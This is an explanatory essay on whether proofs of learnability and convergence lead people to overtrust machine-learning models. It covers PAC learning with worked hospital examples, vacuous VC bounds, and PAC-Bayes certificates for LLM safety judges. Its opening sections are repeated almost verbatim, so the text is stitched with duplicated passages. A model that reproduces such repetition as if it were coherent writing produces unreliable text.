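# Do provable learnability guarantees encourage overtrust and misuse of machine-learning models?

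## The argument and where it comes from

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer works out from examples, rather than one a person writes. A hospital that wants to know which patients are likely to get worse can give a learning program several years of records, each with a note of what happened to the patient. The program then adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those outcomes about as well as they can. The fit to old records matters little in itself, because the hospital already knows what happened to those patients and wants predictions about new ones. Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a model that predicts the old cases well will also predict new ones well.

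The best-known results in learning theory are learnability guarantees. If the training examples come from the same source as the cases the model will later be used on, and there are enough of them, the learning method will, with high probability, find a model whose error is close to that of the best model it could have chosen. If all the available models are poor, a poor one satisfies the guarantee. Convergence guarantees are related results showing that, under stated conditions, a training procedure or an estimate approaches a particular target as the steps or the data increase. Both kinds of theorem depend on assumptions, and a theorem can be correct even if its assumptions don't hold where people rely on it, such as in a particular hospital.

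Some researchers worry about how such proofs affect the people who hear of them. A doctor who learns that a model is "provably" good may trust it more than the proof warrants. The same assurance may also encourage people to build their own models even though they can't check the proof's premises. Mathematics alone will not settle whether this happens, because it is a claim about human behaviour and could be true even if every theorem in the field is correct.

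### Trust, reliance and misuse

Overtrust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. Overreliance is the behaviour that may follow, which is acting on the system's output when it is wrong. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A doctor who overtrusts a model might still override it because a colleague objects, and a tired doctor might accept a bad recommendation without having any opinion of the model. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of overreliance.

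"Misuse" has several meanings. In the argument about guarantees, it means using a model outside the conditions it is fit for, usually by mistake. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley applied the word to overreliance itself in a 1997 article on how people use automation. By their definition, a pilot who stops watching a sound autopilot in good weather is misusing it, even though the autopilot is fit for those conditions. Machine-learning authors often use the word for the malicious use of a tool.

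Overtrust also depends on how good the system is. If a doctor trusts a reliable model too little, a guarantee that raises that trust to about the right level helps the doctor. A finding that proofs raise trust would therefore show that they raise overtrust only if the experimenter also knew how much trust the model deserved.

### The four links

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. A theorem holds, but only under its premises.
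2. The result reaches users as "guaranteed" or "provable", and the premises get lost on the way.
3. Decision-makers, the doctors, judges and managers who act on a model's output, trust the model more than the premises allow.
4. People who cannot check the premises start to train, adapt or deploy such models themselves.

The claim about decision-makers and the claim about builders (anyone who trains, adapts or deploys a model, with or without training in the subject) deserve separate treatment, because either could be true without the other. A guarantee might lead doctors to give too much weight to a model that experts built carefully, without changing the model itself. Or it might add to the number of bad models by encouraging a small firm to build something it does not understand, while the doctors who receive the product never hear of the theorem and judge the product by its record.

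Hardly anyone disputes that a theorem holds only under its conditions. The evidence here is mathematical, since one can compare those conditions with the intended use. They can be narrow. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes upper limits on the error of safety judges, which are language models that screen another model's answers for harmful content. The limits apply to answers from the same generating model, with the same settings, system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives it) and mix of user prompts. A change in any of these is distribution shift, a difference between the data behind the guarantee and the data the judge meets in use, which the paper does not cover. If an operator rewrites the system prompt, for example, the guarantee applies only to the system as it was before the change.

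In the same work, the computed limit on the error rate for a standard fine-tuning method was 100% on the largest of the four datasets, which any judge satisfies. A heavily compressed version of the method lowered the limit to between about 17% and 23%, but the compressed judges' error rates on the test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. On those figures, a buyer who prefers the judge with the lower limit would choose the one with the worse test record. There may be good reasons to do so, but the buyer would need to understand what the limit measures.

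Evidence that premises are lost on the way to users would come from product documentation, sales material and regulatory files that use the word "guaranteed" without the conditions. Some of the loss happens inside the research papers. In the abstract of *Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2025) announce "rigorous statistical guarantees" for a procedure whose variants train most large models. The abstract does not mention strong convexity, roughly the condition that the error forms a single bowl with one lowest point, which is generally not true of neural networks. This condition appears in the first paragraph of the introduction, and two further assumptions appear some pages later. "Convergence" does not have quite its everyday meaning here either, since with the constant step size they study, training keeps fluctuating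 around a point near the best one. None of this is improper, because specialists expect conditions and know where to look for them. But someone who reads only the abstract will not learn what the guarantees depend on.

There is also reason to doubt that theorems reach users at all. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) observes that practitioners justify a model more by its score on separate test data than by the formal properties of the learning algorithm. If that is right, the typical builder never cites a learnability theorem to anyone, and the doctor using the model has no proof to overtrust. This is a philosopher's description of practice, not a survey, but it fits how most people in the field talk, so the claim that theorems reach users is the step in the argument I would question most.

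## The argument and where it comes from

A machine-learning model is a rule for making predictions that a computer works out from examples, rather than one written by a person. To predict which patients are likely to get worse, for example, a hospital can give a learning program several years of records that include what happened to each patient. The program adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions fit those outcomes about as well as they can. But the hospital already knows how those patients fared, and it wants predictions about new ones. Learning theory is the mathematical study of when success on old cases carries over to new ones.

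The best-known results in learning theory are learnability guarantees. If there are enough training examples, and they come from the same source as the cases the model will be used on, the learning method will, with high probability, find a model whose error is close to that of the best model it could have chosen. If every model it could choose is poor, a poor one satisfies the guarantee. Convergence guarantees are closely related results in which, under stated conditions, a training procedure or an estimate approaches a particular target as the steps or the data increase. The conditions in both kinds of guarantee are premises of a theorem, and the theorem can be correct even when its premises are false in the place that relies on it, such as a hospital.

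Some researchers worry that proofs of this general kind encourage overtrust and misuse. A doctor who learns that a model is "provably" good may trust it more than the proof warrants. The same assurance may lead people to build their own models without being able to check the proof's premises. This is a claim about human behaviour that could be true even if every theorem in the field is correct, so mathematics alone can't settle it.

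### Trust, reliance and misuse

Overtrust is the belief that a system is more reliable than it is. It can lead to overreliance, which is acting on the system's output when that output is wrong. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A doctor who greatly overtrusts a model may still override it because a colleague objects, and a tired doctor may accept a bad recommendation without having any opinion of the model. Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, is one cause of overreliance.

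In the argument about guarantees, "misuse" means using a model outside the conditions it is fit for, generally by mistake. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in a 1997 article on how people use automation, used the word for overreliance itself. In their sense, a pilot who stops watching a sound autopilot in good weather misuses it, even though the autopilot is fit for those conditions. Machine-learning authors often use "misuse" to mean that a malicious person uses a tool to do harm.

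Whether someone overtrusts a system also depends on how good the system is. If a doctor has too little confidence in a reliable model, a guarantee that raises it to about the right level is helpful. So a finding that proofs raise trust would not show that they raise overtrust, unless the experimenter also knew how much trust the model deserved.

### The four links

Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

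1. A theorem holds, but only under its premises.
2. The result reaches users as "guaranteed" or "provable", and the premises get lost on the way.
3. Decision-makers, the doctors, judges and managers who act on a model's output, trust the model more than the premises allow.
4. People who cannot check the premises start to train, adapt or deploy such models themselves.

The claim about decision-makers and the claim about builders (anyone who trains, adapts or deploys a model, whether or not they have studied machine learning) need separate treatment, because either could be true without the other. Doctors might overtrust a model that experts built carefully. Or a guarantee might tempt a small firm to build a model it does not understand, while the doctors who use it never hear of the theorem and judge the model by its record.

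Hardly anyone disputes that a guarantee holds only under its theorem's conditions, and readers can check whether it covers a particular use by comparing those conditions with that use. The conditions can be narrow. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes upper limits on the error of safety judges, which are language models that screen another model's answers for harmful content. The limits apply only if the generating model, its settings, its system prompt (the standing instructions an operator gives it) and the mix of user prompts all stay the same. Changing any of these, for example by rewriting the system prompt, creates distribution shift, a difference between the data behind the guarantee and the data the judge meets in use, which the paper does not cover.

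The same work also shows a less obvious way to misread a guarantee. With a standard fine-tuning method, the computed limit on the error rate for the largest of its four datasets was 100%, which any judge satisfies. A heavily compressed version of the method lowered the limit to between about 17% and 23%, but the compressed judges' error rates on the test data were 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points higher. On those figures, a buyer who chose the judge with the better certificate would get the one with the worse test record. There may be good reasons for that choice, but the buyer would need to understand what the certificate measures.

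Evidence that guarantees lose their conditions on the way to users would come from product documentation, sales material and regulatory files that use the word "guaranteed" without stating the conditions. Some of this loss happens within research papers. In *Statistical Guarantees for High-Dimensional Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Li, Schmidt-Hieber and colleagues (2025) announce "rigorous statistical guarantees" in the abstract for a procedure whose variants train most large models. The abstract does not mention strong convexity, roughly the condition that the error forms a single bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks do not generally meet this condition. The paper states it early in the introduction and adds two further assumptions some pages later. "Convergence" also does not have quite its everyday meaning here, since with the constant step size they study, training ends up fluctuating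 around a point near the best one. None of this is improper, since specialists expect conditions and know where to look for them, but someone who reads only the abstract does not learn what the guarantees depend on.

The weakest part of the argument may be its assumption that users hear about learnability theorems at all. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) observes that practitioners justify a model less by the formal properties of the learning algorithm than by how well the model performs on separate test data. If so, the typical builder seldom cites a learnability theorem, and a doctor using the model has no proof to overtrust. This observation is a philosopher's description of practice, not the result of a survey.

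To test whether a learnability guarantee causes overtrust among decision-makers, researchers would need to give two groups the same model and accuracy figures, tell only one group that a theorem guarantees the model's performance, and count how often each group follows the model when it is wrong. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so the evidence has to come from similar cases. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) at least suggests a mechanism. It is an interview study of people who work with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Only two participants (11%) had used a quantitative measure of confidence on a real system. One reason for wariness was that engineers rightly trust numbers in many other settings, so people without specialist knowledge might trust an unreliable one. On this account, the number does harm because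 people stop looking for the other grounds for trust they would need without it.

Evidence about how a guarantee affects builders would come from records of who builds models, and where the models are used, before and after the guarantee becomes available. Such records would be hard to interpret because easier software tends to arrive over the same years and probably has a larger effect. Misuse can also occur without a theorem. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) reports that users often cannot tell a method's exact field of application, so they have to guess whether it suits their data.

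### Who has made it

The fullest statement of the argument comes from people who produce guarantees, Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2020), in *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing*. They work on robustness, the property that small changes to an input do not change the model's answer. Their technique has a classifier label many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label. It then uses the label counts to compute a region around the original image within which that label cannot change. The output is a certificate, a computed statement that a particular model or prediction has a proven property within stated limits. For one standard set of small images, they used 200,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate fails.

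In their impact statement, they call progress of this kind a double-edged sword. If people adopt it without paying close attention to which guarantees it provides, and especially which it does not, it may give an inexperienced user "a false sense of security" and lead to "wide premature adoption" in self-driving cars and air traffic control. They stress that robustness and accuracy are separate, because a prediction can stay the same under every small disturbance and still be consistently wrong.

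The harms Mohapatra and colleagues list closely match the benefits. A few lines earlier, they hope that the guarantees will bring wider adoption of deep learning and an improved sense of security for the people who use it. Whether a user's sense of security is improved or false depends on whether the model warrants it, which the certificate does not establish. The statement is a prediction by well-placed people and is not based on data about users. It also concerns robustness, though the reasoning extends easily enough to learnability, since a method can find nearly the best model available and that model can still be bad. But a learnability theorem would lead to overtrust less directly, because it applies to a method and stays in the literature, while a robustness certificate applies to a particular prediction and could appear on a user's screen.

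A remark by Yi Hao and Alon Orlitsky, also from 2020, is closer to this subject but claims much less. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) quotes them as naming one potential downside of their work, that the theoretical guarantees "rely on the assumption correctness". In the words quoted, Hao and Orlitsky make only the point about premises and do not predict that anyone will forget the assumptions. Other authors in the same collection write similarly, and one tells the buyer to beware because approximations may fail without warning.

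Several papers from 2026 warn about certificates. In *Certified but Private*, Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026) built a system that lets a company prove its model robust at a given input without revealing the model. It handles networks of up to 2.9 million parameters, taking about five minutes to produce a proof and ten seconds to check it. One of their examples is a clinical model whose risk rating should not change because of a typing error in a patient's symptoms. They caution that owners could present certificates selectively, and that readers could interpret them more broadly than the formal guarantee justifies. Each certificate covers the neighbourhood of one input, so an owner could publish only the favourable ones. They add that secrecy can limit other kinds of inspection, which a robustness certificate does not replace.

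*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) offers a different kind of certificate, also with a hospital as the example. A light workstation sends a clinical record to a remote company and checks that the company really ran the medical language model it claims to have run. The check compares the report with the model's computation, not with the patient's condition, so a medically wrong diagnosis can pass. Even the assurance about the computation is partly statistical, and depends on which parts of the run the hospital chooses to test. A clinician who sees "verified" on a screen could easily assume that more was checked.

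Two papers give shorter, blunter warnings. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which concerns a test for harmful distribution shift in models that predict from tables of data, names "over-trusting the test outside its proven scope" as its main risk. The test is meant to catch the failure of one assurance, but the assurance it provides is also limited in scope. *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026) attributes the error to readers who mistake a certificate that a conclusion follows from its premises for a certificate that the premises are true.

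The claim about builders has older roots in statistics. *Convincing Evidence* (2013) borrows the medical term "off-label" to describe the worry that people will use a method approved for one class of problems on another. It cites Donald Rubin, who in 1984 discussed the risk of recommending methods to people with limited statistical expertise, money and time, a group in which he often included statisticians. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) argues that a developer whose software returns a degree of belief for any hypothesis should assume that users will try any hypothesis, including those for which the results are misleading, unless the developer has identified and flagged them. As a remedy, it proposes a stronger guarantee that holds for every hypothesis a user might try. So the worry about unskilled users can lead to a demand for better theorems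 as well as to suspicion of them.

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) updates this argument for economic statistics, calling the problem "confidence laundering". The paper argues that each rigorous-looking element of an analysis raises the audience's confidence but adds no evidence if the underlying assumptions fail. Artificial intelligence now lets anyone who can write a prompt produce work that looks rigorous, and the analyst typically believes the method is sound. The paper connects the overconfident audience with the unqualified builder more explicitly than anything in the machine-learning literature on guarantees. But it is about finished analyses that look expert, and its argument does not require a theorem.

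Searches of preprints have found no impact statement warning that a proof of learnability or convergence may in itself cause overtrust or attract unqualified builders. The argument extends what researchers have written about robustness, certificates and statistical methods. Similar warnings exist even where nothing is proved. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) notes that explanations of a model can give users "a false sense of trust". Overtrust may therefore come from any sign of rigour, including mathematical proof.

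### What theorists write about consequences

Theorists had a formal occasion to raise the point in 2020, when NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers and found that authors in effect declined to write one for 10% of them. The rate was 25% for papers classed as theory and 24% for optimization, which includes much work on convergence, compared with 2% for applications. Theory statements were also shorter, averaging 117 words, compared with 169 for the whole conference.

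These figures are not fair evidence of indifference. The organisers had told researchers with very theoretical work that they could mark a discussion as not applicable, and three quarters of the theory papers included one anyway. The count also involved judgement. Ashurst and colleagues treated any response over 60 words as a real attempt and labelled the shorter ones by hand, and 45 of their 185 opt-outs were ambiguous.

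Nanayakkara and colleagues analyzed the content of a random sample of 300 of the same statements. In 27, the authors indicated that their work had no foreseeable, negative or ethical consequences because it was theoretical. In another 30, the authors acknowledged that their work was theoretical but described possible or indirect consequences, so theorists who addressed the matter were about evenly split. Wider access to the technology came up in 17 statements, nearly always as a benefit. One set of authors hoped to "help all the amateurs to use machine learning without any hassle". In the exception that Nanayakkara and colleagues single out, the authors worried about easier access for people who would make harmful fake images, which is a concern about malice rather than incompetence. Authors who wrote about making models interpretable likewise presented greater trust as a good outcome.

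In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist that comes close to addressing overtrust. Under its guidance, as reprinted in *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), authors should consider harms from a technology that gives incorrect results, and from misuse "(intentional or unintentional)". They need not point out that a generic algorithm for optimizing neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster. A separate item on limitations covers how a paper's assumptions might fail in practice. An author can answer all of these items honestly without considering how a non-specialist will interpret the word "guarantee". *Credal Learning Theory* answers the broader-impact question by stating that its goal is to advance the theoretical foundations of the field. *Exponential Convergence Guarantees for Iterative Markovian Fitting* (2025), asked about safeguards for releasing data or models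 with a high risk of misuse, replies that theoretical work "does not present such risks". That is a reasonable answer to a question about releasing data and models.

*Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2025) proves a much narrower result than its title suggests. Its theorem shows that training reaches the lowest possible loss at a steady geometric rate. The theorem requires an over-parameterized network (very roughly, one with more adjustable numbers than the data would need), starting weights that satisfy four inequalities, and a step size that satisfies two more. The authors acknowledge that the proof excludes smaller networks, and that the guarantee covers training and does not explicitly extend to running the trained system on new problems. Yet they test an under-parameterized configuration on images of handwritten digits and present its success as support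 for the theory. Their impact statement mentions many potential societal consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

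## What a learnability or convergence theorem proves

The usual definition of learnability goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, who wanted to know which kinds of rule a computer could acquire from examples in a practicable number of steps, without anyone programming the rule in. Theorists now call this probably approximately correct learning, or PAC learning. A standard textbook, *Understanding Machine Learning* by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), defines it with five symbols:

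- H, the hypothesis class, is the set of models that the learning method may choose from. The builder fixes it before looking at the data.
- D, the data distribution, is the source of the cases. It determines how often each kind of case turns up, and with what outcome. Nobody has to know D, but the training examples and the future cases must all come from it, each independently of the others.
- ε (epsilon) is the amount of error the definition tolerates, the "approximately" in the name.
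- δ (delta) is the probability that the method fails because chance has produced a misleading set of training examples. It accounts for the "probably".
- m is the number of training examples.

PAC learnability is a property of a class of models, H. The class is learnable if some method can meet any ε and δ above zero given enough examples, and if the same number of examples suffices for every D. In the realizable case, the theorist assumes that some model in H makes no errors, and the method must find a model whose error is at most ε. In the agnostic case, the theorist doesn't assume this, and the method must find a model whose error is at most ε above that of the best model in H. Reyzin, in *Unprovability comes to machine learning*, describes the general goal as doing as well, or nearly as well, as the best predictor in a family.

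Valiant illustrates the two tolerances with an urn of marbles. If the urn holds at most ten kinds of marble, then after about 2,900 random draws it is 99% likely that the kinds not yet seen make up no more than 1% of the urn, whatever the proportions. If every marble may be of a different kind, no sample of reasonable size reveals much about the rest of the urn. The possibilities have to be limited in advance, and PAC learning does this through the choice of H.

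δ is the chance of drawing an unlucky training set, though it is easy to misread as the chance that the model is wrong about a particular patient. With δ at 1%, up to one training set in a hundred may lead to a model that misses the target, and that training set may show no sign of the problem.

Unlike the textbook's definition, Valiant's also required the method to finish in a feasible time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David treat running time separately, so a class can be learnable in their basic sense even if no computer could find the good model in a feasible time. Valiant gives the example of a cipher that resists attackers who can see the encryption of any message they choose. Nobody can feasibly learn its encryption rule from examples, although the rule is easy to compute. But there are only finitely many such rules of a given size, so they are PAC learnable in the textbook sense, as every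 finite class is.

### How many examples are enough

Suppose a hospital has a list of 20 warning signs and wants a rule that raises an alarm for any patient who shows at least one sign from a chosen subset. Each sign is either in the subset or not, so H contains 2^20 = 1,048,576 rules. Let ε be 0.05 and δ be 0.01.

In the realizable case, the textbook's formula for a sufficient number of examples is

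m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

where |H| is the number of models in H and ln is the natural logarithm. Here ln|H| is 13.86 and ln(1/δ) is 4.61, which gives 370 examples.

The proof starts with any rule whose true error is above 5%. It gets a random patient right less than 95% of the time, so the chance that it gets 370 patients right in a row is below 0.95^370, or about 6 in a billion. There are about a million rules, so the chance that any bad rule survives is at most about 0.6%, which is within the permitted 1%. A rule that fits all 370 patients is therefore very probably a good one. The size of H matters little because the number of examples needed grows only with its logarithm, so doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples.

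In the agnostic case the formula is

m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ) / ε²

and the hospital needs 15,330 examples, about 41 times as many. When a perfect rule exists, a single mistake is enough to eliminate a candidate. When every rule makes mistakes, the method has to compare error rates, and an estimated rate becomes more precise only with the square root of the number of examples. Halving ε doubles the requirement in the realizable case but quadruples it in the agnostic one.

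A builder with 15,330 records can now truthfully guarantee, with 99% confidence, that the learned rule's error rate is within 5 percentage points of the best in the class. To a doctor, "guaranteed to within 5%" probably sounds like an error rate of at most 5%. But if the best of the million rules errs on 30% of patients, a rule that errs on 35% still meets the guarantee. If 33% of patients get worse, that rule is less accurate than never raising an alarm, which would be wrong for only 33% of all patients.

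The builder can prevent this misreading by using the same records to estimate the absolute error. The agnostic proof shows that, with high probability, every rule's error on the training records is within ε/2 (here, 2.5 points) of its true error. If the chosen rule errs on 32% of the records, its true error is very probably between 29.5% and 34.5%. A doctor could use that range, but the relative guarantee is close to useless without it.

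Measuring one finished model's error takes far fewer cases than the agnostic guarantee does. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, shows that 1,060 fresh cases are enough to measure the error to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence. This partly explains why practitioners rely on test scores. However, the fresh cases must still come from D, and a builder who tries many models on them has to allow for the repeated attempts, as Bach (2022) points out in *Formal guarantees in machine learning, statistics, and optimization*. With 1,000 candidate models, the requirement rises to 2,442 cases.

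### Three things called convergence

Theorists use "convergence" for falling training loss and for estimates that approach the truth as data accumulate. In the phrase "uniform convergence", it refers to a property that helps to prove good performance on new cases. Someone told only that a model "provably converges" can't tell which of these the proof concerns.

*Learning Provably Improves the Convergence of Gradient Descent* proves that training loss, the error that a training procedure tries to reduce on the training data, converges at a steady rate. Gradient descent looks for the lowest point of a function by repeatedly stepping downhill. In the paper, a neural network learns to choose the length of each step. The steady rate means that after k rounds of training, the network's loss is at most r^k times its starting value, for some number r below 1.

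The theorem applies only when every problem the network helps to solve consists of minimizing a squared error, with more unknowns than equations. The network must be over-parameterized, with one layer whose width grows in proportion to the number of training problems times the number of unknowns in each. For ten problems with 512 unknowns each, that layer was 5,120 units wide. The network's last layer starts at zero, so that the system at first behaves exactly like ordinary gradient descent, and the random starting weights in the other layers are multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of descent steps. The training steps must also be small enough. In one test, a training step size of 0.0001 worked and 0.001 was unstable, so a limit of this kind seems to matter in practice.

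Even when all of this holds, the theorem's practical value depends on r. If r were 0.999, a thousand rounds could still leave 37% of the original loss.

Such conditions are hard to avoid. Bach notes that general guarantees of finding the lowest point are impossible for functions with many separate valleys, and no one has a guarantee that neural-network training finishes in a feasible time. A theorist can restrict the setting until a proof is possible, or settle for a weaker result, such as convergence to a point that is lowest only among its neighbours.

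Low training loss also does not show that a model works. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) starts from the finding that a large network can fit randomly labelled data perfectly. If a hospital randomly shuffled the outcomes in its patient records, a network could still reach zero training loss by memorizing them, but it could do no better than guess on new patients.

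A different kind of theorem shows that an estimate approaches the truth as the data grow. The simplest is the law of large numbers, by which the average of independent observations approaches its expected value as their number grows. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that this law is only asymptotic and gives no information about the error at any particular sample size. A hospital with 800 records can't use it to tell whether 800 is enough.

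Similar theorems show that a learning method's error approaches that of the best possible predictor of any kind, not just the best model in H. But nobody can say in general how fast this happens. Bach presents a "no free lunch" theorem showing that for any learning method and any rate of improvement, however slow, there is a data distribution on which the method improves more slowly.

The theorist has to assume something about the world to get a definite rate. One mild assumption is that small changes in a patient's measurements never change the best prediction abruptly. In the worst case, the number of examples needed then grows like (1/ε)^(d/2+1), where d is the number of measurements. With 20 measurements, halving ε multiplies the number of examples needed by 2,048. Stronger assumptions reduce this number, but Bach adds that some of the most helpful ones, such as extra smoothness, are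 not easy to check from the data.

A doctor would want a convergence theorem to show that a model will perform well on new cases, which theorists call generalization. PAC theorems address generalization, and theorists usually prove them through uniform convergence. Falling training loss does not establish generalization, and neither does an asymptotic result applied to a fixed number of records.

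### Why classical bounds say little about large networks

Uniform convergence means that the training error is close to the true error for every model in H at once, with a sample size that works for every distribution. In the hospital example, counting the rules was enough to establish it. Many classes contain infinitely many models, and for these the count is usually replaced by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases that the models in H can label in every possible way. For the hospital's rules it is 20. If 20 patients each have a different one of the 20 signs, then whichever patients get worse, some rule selects exactly their signs and fits the outcomes perfectly. With 21 patients, there are more possible patterns of outcomes than rules. *The Fundamental Theorem of PAC Learning* (Shafer, 2021) sets out the central result that a class is PAC learnable, in both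 the realizable and agnostic cases, if and only if its VC dimension is finite.

A finite VC dimension can still be very large. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) notes that the VC dimension of a large network is as large as its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. The classical bound on the gap between training error and true error is roughly the square root of the VC dimension divided by the number of training examples. For a network with a million parameters and 60,000 training images, that is about 4, which means the true error is at most 400 percentage points above the training error. The bound is correct, but theorists call such bounds vacuous because every model satisfies them, including one that is always wrong.

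The VC bound also grows with the size of the network, but *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports that the error of real networks on new cases tends to fall, or at least not to rise, as they get larger. A tighter bound of the same type would not help, because the VC bound is already the best bound that ignores both the data and the training method.

Researchers responded with bounds that depend on the network that training produces, for example on how far its weights have moved from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter tested several of these bounds on a five-layer network that classifies handwritten digits. As the number of training examples, m, increased, the error on new digits fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Quadrupling the data cut the error by nearly half but made the bounds about two and a half times as large.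 The network was trained on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

They also constructed cases in which no refinement of this kind can work. Gradient descent reliably finds models with an error of at most a small ε in these cases, yet uniform convergence gives a bound of at least 1 − ε, even when applied only to those models. The result does not cover training with explicit penalties on large weights, so the method might still work there. But it shows that an excellent model can have a useless guarantee. A buyer who is told that a large network has a classical guarantee could reasonably ask for the bound itself, which will often be above 100%.

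### What non-vacuous bounds achieve

A non-vacuous bound can still guarantee very little. In *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), a bound counts as non-vacuous if it beats random guessing. For GPT-2 Small, an early language model, random guessing scores 15.62 bits (lower is better), the bound is 14.84 bits and the measured figure is 7.37. Random guessing means picking from about 50,000 possible next words or word fragments. The bound guarantees that the model does at least as well as picking from about 29,000, while its measured performance is equivalent to picking from about 165. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous.

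The better recent results rely on compression, within a framework called PAC-Bayes. Before seeing the data, the theorist gives each possible model a weight, with more weight for shorter descriptions. The bound is the chosen model's training error plus a penalty that grows with the length of its description. This extends the hospital calculation, since a rule that takes 20 bits to write down is one of 2^20 rules. A full language model takes billions of bits to describe, so researchers start from an existing model and count only the bits that describe how they changed it.

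*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) applies this idea to models that learn by attempting problems whose answers a program can check. Compression is important because the penalty in the paper's formula grows with the number of bits needed to describe the change. Suppose there are 10,000 training problems and the researchers generate many answers to each. At 95% confidence, the penalty is about 6.4 percentage points if the change takes 100 bits to describe, and nearly 590 points if it takes a million.

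To get the description that short, Zhu and colleagues train a large adaptation of the model in the normal way, then train a much smaller one, with as few as one adjustable number, to imitate it. The small version keeps 84–97% of the accuracy of standard fine-tuning. For mathematics, programming, general-knowledge reasoning and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of the measured accuracy and 9–51% above the model's accuracy before training. These were the first non-vacuous bounds for this kind of training at the billion-parameter scale.

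*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* gets closer still when labelled data are plentiful. For one of its safety judges, sharing a single scaling factor across all layers cut the description of the update from 576 bits to 80. The standard method uses 0.8 million to 28 million bits, so its certified limit was 100% everywhere. The ranges below cover five judges on each dataset, at 95% confidence.

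| Dataset | Labelled examples | Certified limit on error, compressed | Measured error, compressed | Measured error, standard method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Content Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

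On BeaverTails, each certificate is within two percentage points of the measured error, much tighter than bounds of 400%. On Egida, a set of attempts to trick models into unsafe answers, the certificate is about twice the measured error. The certified limit of nearly 40% still rules out a judge that does no better than a coin toss, but an operator might not want to rely on a judge that could be wrong that often.

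The judges are adapted from existing models, and the theorem requires that those models not depend on the examples used to compute the certificate. This is difficult for an outsider to check. The authors write that they are not aware of the benchmarks being in the models' training data, which is a weaker claim than the theorem requires.

It is also unclear whether a builder needs this machinery. The authors compared their certificates with simpler guarantees computed from labelled examples held out of training. On the two smallest datasets, the simpler guarantees became tighter than the certificates once they held out about 10% of the data, and on Aegis about 1% was enough. On BeaverTails the two approaches stayed within 3 points of each other. PAC-Bayes lets the builder train on every example, and it helps theorists study why some adaptations generalize better than others. But for a buyer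 who only wants a trustworthy error rate, an ordinary test on fresh cases will often do as well, and it also works for the more accurate uncompressed judge.

### What the theorems leave out

A tight learnability bound limits average error over the distribution D. Convergence theorems about training loss or growing data do not fill the gaps that remain:

- A single case. An error rate of at most 5% over all patients is not a 95% chance that the prediction for one particular patient is right, since some patients are much harder to predict than others. Conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers for each case, also guarantees only an average success rate in its basic form.
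- A group. If a group makes up a tenth of the patients, a model can be wrong about half of its members and still meet a 5% limit overall, provided it is right about everyone else.
- A later date. If the hospital starts to admit different patients next year, that is distribution shift, and the limit no longer applies.

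## Where a true theorem stops protecting the user

A theorem about learning covers only part of the path from a hospital's aim, such as helping its sickest patients, to a number on a doctor's screen. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning*, divide that path into four steps and describe how trust can break down at each:

1. From the real goal to the data. The analyst collects data that stand in for the people, places and times the decision concerns.
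2. From the data to a mathematical problem. The analyst chooses a model and a quantity to estimate or minimize.
3. From the problem to an algorithm, which may solve it only approximately.
4. From the algorithm to code, which may contain bugs.

Much research focuses on whether algorithms do what they should, probably because that question has a relatively objective answer. Whether the data suit the goal is more a matter of judgement. The number of theorems about a method is therefore a poor guide to where a system using it will fail.

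### From the real goal to the data

One of Broderick and colleagues' examples is an analysis of microcredit, small loans in developing countries. It combined studies of seven programs in seven countries, from Mexico to Mongolia, to inform decisions about lending elsewhere and later. They found that the average effects were sensitive to removing less than 1% of the data. A result that depends on so few households may not hold in an eighth country, even if the statistics are sound.

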